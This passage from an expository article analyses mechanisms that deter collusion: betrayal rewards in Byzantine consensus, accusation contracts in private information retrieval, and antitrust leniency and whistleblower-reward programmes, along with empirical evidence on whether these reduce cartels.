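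### How many betrayers are enough

Let t<sub>0</sub> be the largest whole number below n/3. A value needs n − t<sub>0</sub> confirmations, and a coalition does best to split the honest participants evenly. Each side can then count on (n − k − t)/2 honest votes plus k + t from the coalition. If m members defect, the attack fails when

(n − k − t)/2 + k + t − m < n − t<sub>0</sub>

or m > (k + t − n)/2 + t<sub>0</sub>. With 100 participants, one betrayer can stop a coalition of 34 or 35, and every two further members raise the requirement by one. A coalition of 48 takes eight betrayers.

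If G is the total gain from the attack, the deposit must exceed G × m/(k(t<sub>0</sub> − m + 1)), and the reward is t<sub>0</sub> times the deposit. Suppose that 32 of the 48 colluders are rational and the attack would earn 1,000,000. A deposit of 10,000 is then enough, and the reward is 330,000. If eight members betray the coalition, each has a one-in-eight chance of the reward and otherwise loses its deposit. Their average gain is 32,500, more than the 31,250 each rational member would earn from the attack.

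That comparison only narrowly favours betrayal, and only for a participant that does not mind risk. Seven of the eight betrayers lose 10,000 for helping to stop the attack. A cautious participant might well prefer a share of 31,250 if it expects the attack to succeed.

Members also face a coordination problem. The proof considers a member that knows seven others will betray. A member that expects no one else to betray cannot stop the attack alone, and the protocol rewards only reports that arrive before the attack succeeds. If all 32 members reason this way, none has a reason to report. This problem does not arise when one betrayer is enough to stop the attack, as in the example with seven participants.

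Malicious members cannot be bribed, but their deposits help pay for the reward. In the smaller example, the two rational members together gain 260 from a betrayal (520 − 260) at the malicious member's expense, so they could profit by staging an attack with a malicious partner. The honest participants would lose nothing and would still reach agreement. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli leave open how often a malicious participant would give its money away like this.

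The participants replace the third party. They exclude the colluders they have caught, which leaves the rest of the coalition with less than a third of the remaining votes, and then agree on a winner. This fails if the coalition reaches half of all participants, because late claimants can pose as early ones. If malicious participants alone make up a third or more, they may not need any rational partners, who are the only colluders the reward could persuade to report.

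Some reward of this kind is unavoidable under these network conditions. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can withstand a coalition of a third or more of the participants unless enough of the coalition's rational members prefer to betray it.

### Accusations in private information retrieval

TRAP relies on contradictory signatures, which hosts do not produce when they secretly pool what they know. This problem arises in private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one. She turns her request into k pieces and sends one to each of k servers that hold copies of the database. A single piece reveals nothing about the request, but servers that pool all k pieces can recover it.

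*More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) starts from a guessing game. Someone picks a random bit and splits it among the players. The first to guess correctly wins $2 and the others lose $4 each, while a wrong guess costs $4. If two players pool their pieces and race to answer, each expects to lose $1, so they would do better not to learn the bit.

In the full mechanism, the servers pay deposits into a smart contract. The user adds a random companion request to her real one and publishes commitments to all the pieces. A commitment is a sealed record that its maker can open later but cannot change. She picks k servers at random from a larger pool. They answer both requests and publish commitments to their answers.

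To report collusion, a server submits its own input, a calculation on the pooled pieces, and the result, which might be a single bit of the requested entry. The accused servers must open their commitments, and the contract repeats the calculation. If the result matches, or an accused server does not respond in time, the contract upholds the accusation. Gong and colleagues suggest allowing a few weeks for a response so that an attacker cannot win by knocking a server offline.

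The first server to submit a correct report gets a reward. The others pay a penalty and lose their service fees, while a false accuser pays a fine. An accusation is therefore a bet like those of Geffner and Tennenholtz. A server that guesses one bit at random is right half the time. A server that already knows what the user wants has a 75% chance of being right, because it can't tell the real request from the companion. For such guesses to lose money on average, the fine must be more than three times the reward. The reward must also be less than the combined fees of the other k − 1 servers, or a user could profit by helping one server frame the rest.

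If the servers collude only once, the client doesn't need to offer a reward. Once they know the secret, each hurries to report the others and escape the penalty, and only one can be first. If the secret is worth V to each server, collusion is unprofitable when

fee + (k − 1)/k × penalty > V

With V = 100 and a fee of 1, two servers need a penalty above 198 each, but five servers need only about 124 each, because each has a smaller chance of being the first to report. A server can also join the plot, supply false data and report the others, so in equilibrium the servers either refuse to collude or give each other useless inputs.

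### Why repeated collusion requires many servers

A host that reports its partners loses the chance to collude with them again. Gong and colleagues, like Belenkiy and colleagues, address this by drawing the hosts at random for every query. In a large pool, a host will rarely be drawn with its former partners again, so a small reward makes up for the lost opportunities.

The table applies their formulas to a secret worth 100, for servers that value a payment in the next round at 99% of the same payment today. The figures are lower limits, and each fee is the total the user pays per query.

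| Servers in the pool | Reward, 2 servers queried | Fees, 2 servers queried | Reward, 3 servers queried | Fees, 3 servers queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,125 | 6,188 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 398 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 5.94 |

With 100 servers, the user would pay 200 to protect a secret worth 100. The mechanism suits public blockchains, where thousands of computers hold the same data, but would be far too expensive for a client choosing among ten cloud companies. Gong and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could work if the operator replaces all the servers at set intervals, so that their dealings have a known end.

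### Malicious servers and trusted coalitions

Malicious servers have no reason to report, so every query must include at least two rational ones. If 10% of a pool of 10,000 are malicious, and the user accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance of drawing fewer than two rational servers, she must query 15 servers. The fees calculated from the same formulas then exceed 206, about twice what the secret is worth. She can lower the fees only by accepting more risk or finding a larger pool.

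A malicious server could also make a false report, pay the fine and read the secret when the accused servers open their commitments. To prevent this, the accused can give a zero-knowledge proof that the accusation is false, without revealing their inputs. A user who knows all the pieces could also frame servers, so if the user may be malicious, the user and servers must generate the pieces together without the user seeing them.

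Gong and colleagues estimate that on Ethereum it costs $8.63 to set up the contract, $0.74 to post a request, $0.18 for each response and $0.06 to collect each fee. A query to two servers therefore costs about $1.22. An accusation costs $0.41, plus $0.11 to $0.51 for an ordinary check or $4.20 for a zero-knowledge one. Most of the cost of a normal query would remain without the reporting mechanism, but the companion request doubles the servers' work.

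The contract replaces the third party because it can repeat a small calculation by itself. It needs outside help only when an accused server objects that the result does not depend on the pieces. An external service then checks the program for a fee. The contract also assumes that every piece is needed to reveal the request. If fewer than k pieces were enough, it might penalise servers that took no part. Gong and Kate turned to secrets with a threshold in their 2025 paper on verifiable secret sharing.

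When the user queries three servers, her secret is at risk if a coalition of servers that trust each other completely receives at least two of the pieces. In a pool of 10,000 servers, the chance of this is 0.03% for a coalition of 100, 2.8% for 1,000 and 50% for 5,000.

Whether coalitions grow that large depends on how the secret's value changes as more servers learn it. If every member gains the full value however many there are, all the servers have a reason to join. If the members divide a fixed sum, a coalition facing queries to two servers gains nothing by growing beyond two members. With three servers per query, it has an incentive to grow to 7,499 of the 10,000 servers. Querying two servers therefore keeps coalitions small, but then a single malicious server in the query leaves the user without two rational ones.

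## Deciding who is forgiven and how much to pay: the rules of antitrust leniency

Competition authorities have been forgiving colluders that report on their partners since 1978, nearly forty years before Dong and colleagues wrote the Traitor's contract. They target cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or share out a market. The firms correspond to the hosts, the authority to the client, and fines to deposits. But a client already holds the deposit, while an authority has to win a case before it can collect a fine, so leniency has to produce evidence as well as distrust among the firms.

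### From discretion to a guarantee

Under the American policy of 1978, prosecutors could choose whether to excuse a firm that confessed before they had opened an investigation. The 1993 revision, which Sauvagnat (2010) calls path-breaking in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, gave full amnesty automatically to the first firm to report a cartel that the Justice Department was not yet investigating. A firm that came forward later could still get some leniency. In 1994 the department added a policy for individuals, so that an executive could go to prosecutors without her employer.

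The guarantee matters because applicants have to admit to a crime first. Under the old policy, applicants learned only afterwards how prosecutors would treat them. The Traitor's contract solves the same problem by holding the client's money before the reporter commits itself.

The value of leniency depends on the penalty it cancels, and American penalties rose steeply in this period. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990 and to $100 million in 2004, and courts can exceed that maximum, imposing fines of up to twice the firms' gains or the victims' losses. The 2004 law also raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten. When the vitamin cartel broke up in 1999, Rhône-Poulenc cooperated and paid no American fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF $225 million.

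The policy's text then stayed the same until 2022, according to *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022). The 2022 revision added requirements for firms on reporting, repairing the harm and preventing a repeat.

### What an applicant must do today

The current rules are in the Justice Department's *7-3.000*, the chapter of its manual on criminal antitrust cases. A firm can apply under Type A or Type B, depending on how much the department already knows.

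| | Firm, Type A | Firm, Type B | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the department may already have | No investigation, and no information from anyone else | Some evidence, but too little for a likely conviction of the applicant | No investigation, and no information from anyone else |
| Must the applicant report promptly on discovering the offence? | Yes | Yes | No such condition |
| Must it try to compensate victims and improve compliance? | Yes | Yes | No such condition |
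| Can a leader, an originator or a party that coerced others qualify? | No | No | No |
| Does leniency cover the firm's current staff? | Yes, if they cooperate | Only if the department agrees | Does not apply |

Every applicant must also confess fully and cooperate until the investigation ends. A firm's confession must come from the company itself, so it is not enough for a few employees to admit their own part. A Type B applicant must be the first to qualify, and the department can still refuse leniency if it thinks granting it would be unfair to the others.

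An applicant first seeks a marker, which holds its place in the queue. To get one, a firm's lawyers name their client, identify the product or industry, and describe the conduct in general terms. While one applicant holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. The applicant then gathers its evidence and receives a conditional letter. The final letter normally comes only after all the prosecutions are over, so the firm's leniency may depend on its continued good behaviour for years.

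### The European version

The European Union introduced its own leniency policy in 1996, which offered ranges of fine reductions rather than a guarantee like the American one. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 1999) lists the terms. A firm that reported before an inquiry opened could have its fine cut by 75% to 100%, so it might still owe a quarter. The cut was 50% to 75% if an investigation was under way but had not produced enough evidence for a decision, and 10% to 50% for lesser help, such as adding evidence or not contesting the facts. The policy reduced only fines because EU competition law has no criminal penalties.

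Accounts differ on whether the European Commission's 1996 leniency policy allowed later reporters to benefit. Motta and Polo say only the first firm to cooperate could receive a reduced fine, while Sauvagnat says the policy had neither a first-informant rule nor full leniency. Sauvagnat attributes the Commission's revisions of the policy in 2002 and 2006 to the American combination of heavy fines and a clear advantage for the first to report.

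A case against car glass makers shows how the 2002 rules treated a firm that came forward late. An anonymous informant tipped off the Commission, which searched several factories in 2005. Asahi Glass and its European subsidiary applied for leniency only after the searches, and the Commission halved their fine in return for further evidence. The fines totalled €1,383 million, of which Saint-Gobain owed €896 million.

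### How cheap forgiveness can help a cartel

A firm that can confess for a reduced fine if it is investigated has less to fear from joining a cartel. Motta and Polo (2003) were among the first to analyse this effect. In their model, the authority opens an investigation each year with probability α. If no firm confesses, the authority proves its case with probability p, and each firm then pays the full fine F. One confession is enough to convict every firm, and each firm that confesses pays a reduced fine R. Convicted firms compete from then on. If the authority fails to prove its case, it never investigates that cartel again.

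Let M be a firm's yearly profit from colluding, N its profit from competing, and D what it earns in one year by undercutting partners who keep their prices high. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of money next year. If the firms expect to confess when investigated, they can sustain a cartel when

δ ≥ (D − M) / ((1 − α)(D − N) − αR)

The reduced fine R appears only in the denominator, with a minus sign. Lowering R raises the denominator and so lowers the right-hand side, which allows some firms that were too impatient to collude to do so.

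As an invented example, take two firms with N = 0, M = 100, D = 180 and δ = 0.8. The authority investigates one year in five and the full fine is 300. A firm that undercuts its partner from the start earns 180 and pays no fine, because it never took part. If an investigation always ends in a fine of R, the value V of joining the cartel satisfies V = 100 + 0.8 × (0.2 × (−R) + 0.8V), which gives

V = (100 − 0.16R) / 0.36

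At the full fine of 300, joining the cartel is worth 144, less than the 180 needed for it to form. With amnesty for everyone who confesses, joining is worth 278, so the cartel forms. Joining is worth 180 when the reduced fine R is 220, so any lower R allows a cartel that the full fine would have prevented.

This assumes that the authority always wins. When it may lose, forgiveness also has a benefit, as the next table shows.

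| Chance of conviction without a confession | Full fine for everyone | Amnesty for all who confess |
|---|---|---|
| Below 62.5% | The cartel forms, and some investigations end it | The same, because both firms do better by staying silent |
| 62.5% to 90% | The cartel forms, and most investigations end it | The cartel forms, and the first investigation ends it |
| Above 90% | No cartel forms | The cartel forms, and the first investigation ends it |

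If 70% of investigations succeed, for instance, joining the cartel is worth 251 even with the full fine, so the authority cannot prevent it. Once the authority investigates, a firm that stays silent has a 70% chance of paying 300 and a 30% chance of continuing to collude, which is worth 500. Silence is therefore worth −60 on average, so a firm would rather confess and get 0. Amnesty then raises the share of investigations that succeed from 70% to 100%. At 95%, the same amnesty does harm, because the full fine would have deterred the firms from colluding.

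Motta and Polo conclude that leniency is a second-best tool, for an authority that can't afford to prevent cartels outright. Firms confess only if they fear conviction, so the authority still has to fund prosecutions with money it could have spent on finding more cartels. A client that holds the deposits and can prove collusion without help is in the bottom row of the table and should offer no discount. Most clients with a secret to protect are nearer the top row, where even a full pardon brings no reports.

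Free confession can also strengthen a cartel by giving its members a way to punish each other. If a firm undercuts its partner, the partner could report it and make it pay 300, but without leniency the partner would also pay 300, so the threat is hard to believe. Amnesty spares the partner that payment. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006), whom Sauvagnat cites, found this effect in illegal dealings between two parties. It disappears if the firm that breaks the agreement reports first, since the partner then has no amnesty left to claim.

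### How a reward can break it

A firm can also sign the cartel agreement, undercut its partner and report the agreement in the same year. Without leniency, it would be convicted and fined along with its partner. Sauvagnat credits Spagnolo (2004) and Rey (2003) with observing that amnesty makes betrayal more attractive by removing the reporting firm's fine.

Suppose the authority in the example wins 70% of its investigations and forgives only firms that report before an investigation opens. A firm that undercuts and reports earns 180, compared with 251 for continuing to collude. Amnesty alone therefore doesn't make betrayal the better choice, but any reward above 71 does. Each firm can work this out about the other, so neither has a reason to sign.

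Spagnolo (2004) favours a reward equal to the fines on all the other conspirators and shows that it can deter collusion completely. Here that reward is 300, and a firm that betrays its partner earns 480. The partner's fine covers the reward, so the two firms can't profit by staging a betrayal.

The reward's effect depends on the size of the fines. Two firms that expect never to be investigated each value their cartel at 500, slightly more than the 480 from betrayal, so the fine, and with it the reward, would have to exceed 320 to break up the cartel. Four such firms with the same individual profits would be easier to break up, since a fine of 300 on each of the other three adds up to a reward of 900. More patient firms are harder to break up. At δ = 0.95, an undisturbed cartel is worth 2,000 to each member, and two firms would keep colluding unless the fine exceeded 1,820.

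Rewards to employees can work with much smaller sums. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2006), as Sauvagnat summarises them, argue that a firm has to bribe its own staff to keep quiet if each could collect a reward for reporting. Suppose ten employees know about the cartel and any of them could claim 50. An employee who discounts the future as the firm does would need at least 10 a year to stay silent, because 10 a year for ever is worth 50 today. Paying all ten would use up the firm's entire collusive profit of 100, although the reward is only a sixth of the fine.

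### Who should qualify, and when

Leniency can cover only the first reporter or later ones too. If only the first escapes the fine, the two firms in the example pay an average of 150 when both rush to confess, which is still below the 220 needed to deter them. In a group of four, the average rises to 225 and the cartel doesn't form, so the rule works better in larger groups.

Sauvagnat finds that the best scheme forgives a firm only if no other firm reports. Under that scheme, two firms that both confess pay 300 each, and joining the cartel is worth only 144. Geffner and Tennenholtz's scheme also penalises two players who report at the same time. But under such rules a firm gains nothing by confessing if it expects its partner to confess too. A queue with markers largely avoids this problem, because two applications rarely arrive at the same moment.

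The case for forgiving later reporters depends on how much the first reporter's evidence can prove. Motta and Polo assume that one member's documents are enough to convict the whole cartel. When they aren't, the authority needs a second witness, and the Commission reduced a firm's fine to get one in the car glass case. In the United States, a firm that wasn't the first to report can also reduce its fine by disclosing a different cartel. Under this policy, called Amnesty Plus, it receives amnesty for the second cartel and a substantial discount on its fine for the first. In 2003 an American official said that about half of the Justice Department's international cartel investigations had started with evidence from a separate case.

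**Before or after an investigation opens.** Leniency after an investigation opens lowers the expected fine for colluding, since firms can wait to see whether they are investigated before confessing. An authority with a weak case may still want to offer it, and in Sauvagnat's model it can benefit from keeping the strength of its case secret. In the example, firms confess when they think the chance of conviction is above 62.5%. If the authority wins 90% of its strong cases and none of its weak ones, it can investigate both kinds, and firms will confess in all of them as long as no more than about 30% are weak. Above that proportion, the average chance of conviction falls below 62.5% and firms don't confess.

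A counter-collusion contract makes bluffing harder because its terms are public and a program either has the proof or does not. The client could still keep secret how closely it watches its hosts.

The American rules deny leniency to a firm that led or originated the cartel, and the 1996 European policy denied it to the cartel's promoter. The exclusion is partly about fairness, but it also stops a ringleader from profiting by starting a cartel and then reporting it.

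There are two objections to excluding the ringleader from leniency. It probably knows the most, and excluding it gives the other members a partner they can trust not to report them. The first objection may matter less in practice, because a minor member can often supply enough information to start a case. In the graphite electrodes cartel, the firm that cooperated had played only a secondary role, but its information led prosecutors to the evidence that produced the others' guilty pleas. The second objection matters little when there are only two hosts, since the follower can still report. Exclusion is then the safer rule, as long as the client can establish who proposed the collusion. A ringleader that expects the client to check will try to make it look as if the follower proposed it.

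Amnesty cancels a fine that the reporter might otherwise have paid, so it is worth little to a colluder that doesn't expect to be caught. A reward keeps its value even when detection is unlikely. Sauvagnat leaves rewards out of his model because he considers them politically unfeasible in most places, although he accepts that they would deter every cartel in the model. An authority has to justify such payments to the public, but a client spending its own money doesn't.

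**Firms or individuals.** Most cartels depend on a few people, and in the United States those people risk prison. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter in a legal handbook, describes the American policy for individuals as designed to create friction between a company and its culpable employees. A company that hesitates may lose its chance at Type A leniency because one of its managers has already reported the cartel to prosecutors.

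The objection is that employees who are competing with their employer to report first have no reason to raise the matter internally, even though the company might stop the offence sooner. Employees also have more to lose than a fine. Spagnolo (2007), again according to Sauvagnat, cites sociological research showing that whistleblowers' careers and private lives suffer badly, which suggests that small rewards will attract few of them.

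When a client has only two or three hosts, including the hosts' employees greatly increases the number of possible reporters. A host that leaks a secret needs engineers to extract it and managers to approve the sale. Deposits held in the company's name don't reach these employees, but a reward payable to individuals would.

**Claims by victims.** American leniency protects a firm from criminal charges, but the firm still owes its victims compensation and must make its best efforts to pay it. This is fair to customers who overpaid, but it makes reporting more expensive. Suppose the victims in the example can claim 100 from each firm once the cartel becomes known. A reporter is certain to face the claim, while a silent colluder faces it only if the authority wins. The smallest reward that makes betrayal worthwhile then rises from 71 to 140.

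The client is usually the victim, so it can waive its own claims in the contract, but not those of other people. If the shares protect customers' medical records, a host that reports a leak also gives those customers evidence for a lawsuit, and the client would have to promise to cover the cost.

### Cash rewards in practice

Few competition authorities pay for information, and those few pay individuals. South Korea began doing so in April 2005. Two months later, its Fair Trade Commission paid 66.87 million won, about $63,700, to an anonymous informant on a cartel of six makers of welding rods. The informant had supplied the names of the executives involved, their meeting place and the details of their agreements. The United Kingdom's Office of Fair Trading began offering rewards of up to £100,000 in March 2008. Sauvagnat reported these terms in 2010.

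These sums are far smaller than those in the theory. Spagnolo's formula would have paid Rhône-Poulenc at least $725 million for reporting the vitamin cartel, which is what Roche and BASF together paid in American fines. An employee needs far less, as the example of the ten employees showed, but £100,000 may not make up for a lost career.

The United States had no reward for antitrust informants until July 2025, when the Justice Department started a programme with the Postal Service. The partnership is necessary because the Postal Service has the legal power to pay rewards. The partnership also limits the programme to offences that affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. However, the offence need not have cost the Postal Service any money, according to Axinn, a law firm that reported on a 2026 panel with a Postal Inspection Service official.

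An informant can receive 15% to 30% of the money collected if the fines and other recoveries total at least $1 million, so the smallest award at the standard rates is $150,000. Informants on the same case share at most 30%. According to Axinn, the Postal Inspection Service also considers the risk an informant took when it recommends an amount, and someone who agreed to record conversations may receive more.

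The Antitrust Division and the U.S. Postal Service made their first whistleblower payment on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a scheme at an online auction of used cars. Employees at the auction company gave a buyer access to rivals' confidential bids, agreed with that buyer on the most that either would bid, and used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealers. EBLOCK, which had bought the auction company in November 2020, did not act immediately to end the scheme, which continued until February 2022. It agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million. The Postal Service was involved because the participants had sent some documents by mail.

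The informant received $1 million, or 30.5% of the fine, slightly more than the stated maximum. In its announcement, the department didn't explain the difference or say whether the informant had taken part in the scheme. A senior official warned companies in the same announcement that their employees now have a reason to reach the department first.

The programme is designed to limit the damage to internal reporting. According to Axinn, an employee who tells her company first can still claim a reward, even if the company is the first to tell the department. Her information must have triggered the company's internal investigation, and she must give it to the department within 120 days of reporting it internally. The company can then apply for Type A leniency while she collects the reward.

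One drawback is that informants may wait years for the money, because it comes out of a fine that must first be collected. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate programme for fraud, which pays when prosecutors file charges. According to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026), awards range from $10,000 to $30,000, the Treasury has set aside $25 million, and the programme will run for an initial three years. It covers fraud against health care schemes and a list of federal benefit programmes, but not cartels. Informants who take the early payment can still seek larger awards under other programmes.

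The fraud programme excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, with a discretionary exception for people who were plainly among the least culpable. Leniency, by contrast, forgives only participants. A counter-collusion contract could not adopt the fraud programme's exclusion, because when two hosts secretly pool their shares, there may be nobody else who knows about it and can report them.

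## Whether leniency and rewards have reduced cartels

Harrington and Chang (2015) argue in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* that firms' readiness to apply for leniency, the usual measure of its success, does not show whether there are fewer cartels. Many applications may mean that the programme frightens colluders, or only that there are many colluders. They collect examples from four countries. In 2005 Scott Hammond, an American antitrust official, said that the Justice Department was receiving about two applications a month. South Africa began its programme in 2004 and was receiving about three a month by 2009–10. German firms filed 122 applications between 2000 and 2005. In Spain, firms queued outside the competition authority a week before its programme opened in June 2008.

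### Why the number of discoveries can mislead

Nobody can count secret cartels, so researchers have to infer their number from the ones that authorities catch. Suppose that ten new cartels form every year and each lasts until the authority catches it, which happens to one in ten every year. The number of cartels then holds steady at 100, and the authority finds ten a year. If leniency doubles the chance of discovery, the authority finds 20 in the first year. It then finds fewer each year as the number of cartels falls, until it is again finding ten a year, with only 50 cartels left. If fear of discovery also cuts the number of new cartels to six a year, the authority eventually finds six a year, and the number of cartels falls to 30.

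A jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level suggests that a programme detects cartels and deters new ones. This pattern isn't proof, because discoveries would also fall for some years if the authority stopped looking for cartels.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, derived predictions from a model of cartel behaviour and tested them on all American cartel indictments and information reports (charges filed without a grand jury) over 20 years. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, put the number of indictments at 222, from 1985 to 2005. Miller's results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

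This is good evidence for leniency, but it comes from one reform in one country, and enforcement changed in other ways at about the same time. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine tenfold in 1990, three years before the leniency reform, and prosecutors began to pursue international cartels around 1991.

### A longer record with weaker results

Levenstein and Suslow looked at a longer period and found less of an effect. They assembled data on 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, of which 329 fixed prices and 195 rigged bids. Their statistical analysis uses the 247 price-fixing cartels with sufficiently complete records. They estimated how a cartel's chance of breaking up in a given year varied with interest rates, the business cycle, the finances of firms in the industry, and the 1993 reform.

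Cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as theory predicts, because firms then care less about future profits. The 1993 reform had no significant effect on breakups. Cartels in the analysis lasted an average of 5.64 years, close to the five and a half years in an earlier set of cases from 1961 to 1987.

The estimates for new cartels are slightly more favourable. Fewer formed after 1993, but the difference was not statistically significant. Levenstein and Suslow take this as some support for the amnesty programme, which seems generous. Their data include only cartels that prosecutors caught, so a cartel that formed in 2006 and was still secret in 2013 is missing. Such gaps make formation appear to decline towards the end of the period even if it didn't. On the other hand, the data contain only about five new cartels a year, so even a useful programme might not produce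 a significant result.

Levenstein and Suslow suggest that their result differs from Miller's because leniency changed which cartels prosecutors pursued. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Justice Department broke up many local cartels of small firms, for example in highway construction. After 1993, the defendants were more often multinationals, and prosecutors were less likely to uncover local cartels on their own. Leniency could have exposed some cartels and let others last longer, leaving the average duration about the same.

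Brenner (2009) examined cartels from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the first European leniency programme, of 1996, had made collusion harder. The programme's terms may be part of the reason. A firm that reported before an inquiry could still owe a quarter of its fine. A firm that trusted its partners to stay silent would therefore save money by reporting only if it thought the chance of conviction was above 25%.

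The 2002 revision came too late to have much influence on Brenner's data. Harrington and Chang report a count by the economist Jun Zhou that also covers the first decade after the revision. Between 1996 and 2012 the European Commission granted leniency in 110 cases, and a firm applied before the cartel had ended in only 13. In the other 97, leniency didn't stop the collusion, though it may have helped the Commission punish the members.

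### How applications can crowd out investigations

If most leniency applications come from cartels that have already ended, handling them can take up staff who would otherwise pursue active cartels. In Harrington and Chang's model of this effect, the authority discovers a fraction q of cartels from sources such as customers, employees and merger documents. It investigates a fraction r of those and wins a fraction s of its investigations, so a cartel that nobody reports faces a chance q × r × s of conviction. The win rate s falls as the caseload grows, because the authority's budget doesn't grow with it.

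Firms in the model apply for leniency only after their cartel collapses, which happens when the market is so profitable that a firm would earn more by undercutting the others than by continuing to collude. The firms then have no collusive profits left to protect, and each hurries to apply before the others. The authority always wins these leniency cases, and each takes λ times as much work as an ordinary case, where λ is at most 1.

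Suppose there are 100 cartels and 20 collapse each year. The authority discovers one cartel in five and investigates all it discovers. The table compares one year with and without leniency, assuming leniency cases take as much work as any other (λ = 1). The win rates are invented.

| | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Cases against collapsed cartels | 4 | 20 |
| Cases against active cartels | 16 | 16 |
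| Total caseload | 20 | 36 |
| Share of ordinary cases won | 75% | 50% |
| Convictions | 15 | 28 |
| Active cartels shut down | 12 | 8 |

Convictions almost double, but the authority shuts down a third fewer active cartels. A collapsed cartel takes up an average of q × r cases' worth of work without leniency and λ with it, so the caseload grows whenever λ > qr. In the example, a leniency case would have to take less than a fifth of the usual work to reduce the caseload.

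Leniency also has a deterrent effect, which works in the other direction. When a two-firm cartel collapses, one firm now always pays the full fine and the other escapes, so each expects to pay half. Without leniency, each expected to pay 15% of the fine, the chance of being caught. In a year when the cartel doesn't collapse, the risk falls from 15% to 10%. If x is the chance that the cartel collapses in a given year, its members' expected fine for that year rises when

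0.5x + 0.1(1 − x) > 0.15

or x > 12.5%. Fragile cartels are worse off under leniency, and stable ones are better off.

Harrington and Chang find the same mixed effect in their simulations. In one simulation, a cartel could form before leniency was introduced as long as undercutting earned a firm no more than 1.55 times its collusive profit. Leniency lowered that limit to 1.52, which ruled out cartels in some industries, but the most stable cartels could last longer.

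They prove that leniency increases the total number of cartels if λ > qr, fines are low enough, and some cartels would collapse anyway. Choosing ordinary cases more carefully doesn't solve this problem if the authority accepts every leniency application. If leniency cases take little enough work, fewer cartels form. The authority then has fewer ordinary cases and wins a larger share of them, which deters still more cartels. Leniency also reduces cartels when the authority was catching almost none before, since there are few investigations to crowd out.

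The evidence that real authorities meet the harmful conditions is anecdotal, as Harrington and Chang acknowledge. In 2007 the European Commission's cartel directorate had about 60 staff and 50 open cartel cases. Kai-Uwe Kühn, who served as the Commission's chief economist, said in 2010 that leniency cases seemed to take as long as any others. Some countries also set very low maximum fines. Japan's limit was $5 million, and Chile's was about $25 million when its authorities were pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market worth about $1 billion a year.

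An authority might not notice the damage, because in the example the figures it publishes would rise while it closed fewer working cartels. In 2007 the head of the Antitrust Division reported figures of this kind to Congress: almost 30,000 days of jail time, a record, and more than $630 million in fines.

Harrington and Chang suggest comparing the longest-lived and shortest-lived cartels before and after a reform. If the longest-lived cartels last longer and the shortest-lived end sooner, leniency is probably weakening other enforcement. But researchers only know the lifetimes of cartels that authorities discover, and leniency changes which cartels they discover. The most fragile cartels may also stop forming, which would remove them from the later data.

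### Experiments in which every cartel is visible

Laboratory experimenters can see the cartels that nobody reports. Participants play firms that choose prices and can agree to collude, and the experimenter varies the law. Harrington and Chang cite five such studies, including Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) and Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008). These studies generally found that leniency reduced the number of cartels, but in some of them the cartels that did form charged higher prices.

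Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested rewards as well, with participants in Stockholm and Rome.

| Rule | Effect on collusion | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fines without leniency | Fewer cartels formed | Cartels charged more |
| Fines with leniency | Fewer still formed, but the survivors were more stable | Prices were lower after a conviction |
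| Rewards for reporting | Participants reported cartels systematically | Prices fell |
| Leniency for everyone except the ringleader | Deterrence was unchanged | Prices rose |

Fines raised cartel prices because participants used them against each other. A participant whose partner had undercut the agreed price would report the cartel and pay a fine to make the partner pay one too. This made undercutting riskier and helped members keep prices high.

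Leniency stabilised the surviving cartels in a different way. After a conviction, participants were less likely to collude again, and prices stayed lower. Members seem to have expected this and so avoided anything that might end the cartel.

In the earlier antitrust example, undercutting earned a firm 180 at once, and an undisturbed cartel was worth 500 to it. With the same discount factor of 0.8, if the firms resume colluding after one year of competition, undercutting is worth 180 + 0.8² × 500 = 500, the same as staying in the cartel. If they never resume, undercutting is worth only 180. Leniency can therefore keep an existing cartel together by making collusion harder to restart.

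Rewards avoided this outcome because participants had a reason to report even a cartel that was going well. This is the clearest experimental support for paying reporters instead of only forgiving them. The evidence on whether a contract should exclude ringleaders is mixed. Denying them leniency didn't weaken deterrence, but prices rose, which suggests that the exclusion may have helped the remaining cartels. This fits the earlier objection that members can trust an excluded ringleader.

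According to Harrington and Chang, a result in the 2012 version of this study suggests that leniency can work even when the authority has no chance of discovering a cartel by itself. Their own model assumes that firms will all stay silent if silence is safe for everyone. But whether silence is safe for a firm depends on what its partner does. Suppose that a collapsed cartel has two members, the fine is 300, and the first to report pays nothing. If the partner stays silent, a firm pays nothing whether it reports or not. If the partner reports, staying silent costs the firm 300, while reporting too costs it 150 on average. Reporting never leads to a higher fine, so a firm with any doubt about its partner has a reason to report.

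Such doubts may be stronger among some people than others. Spagnolo and colleagues found differences between Stockholm and Rome and suggest that culture could affect which rules work best. A client should therefore be wary of assuming that its hosts will distrust each other as much as the participants in an experiment did.

### Fewer applications, for reasons that are hard to separate

More than 50 jurisdictions had leniency programmes by the time Harrington and Chang wrote. The law firm Allen & Overy later described a widely reported fall in applications around the world in recent years. In January 2024, however, a senior European Commission official said that applications there had risen in 2023 for the third year running.

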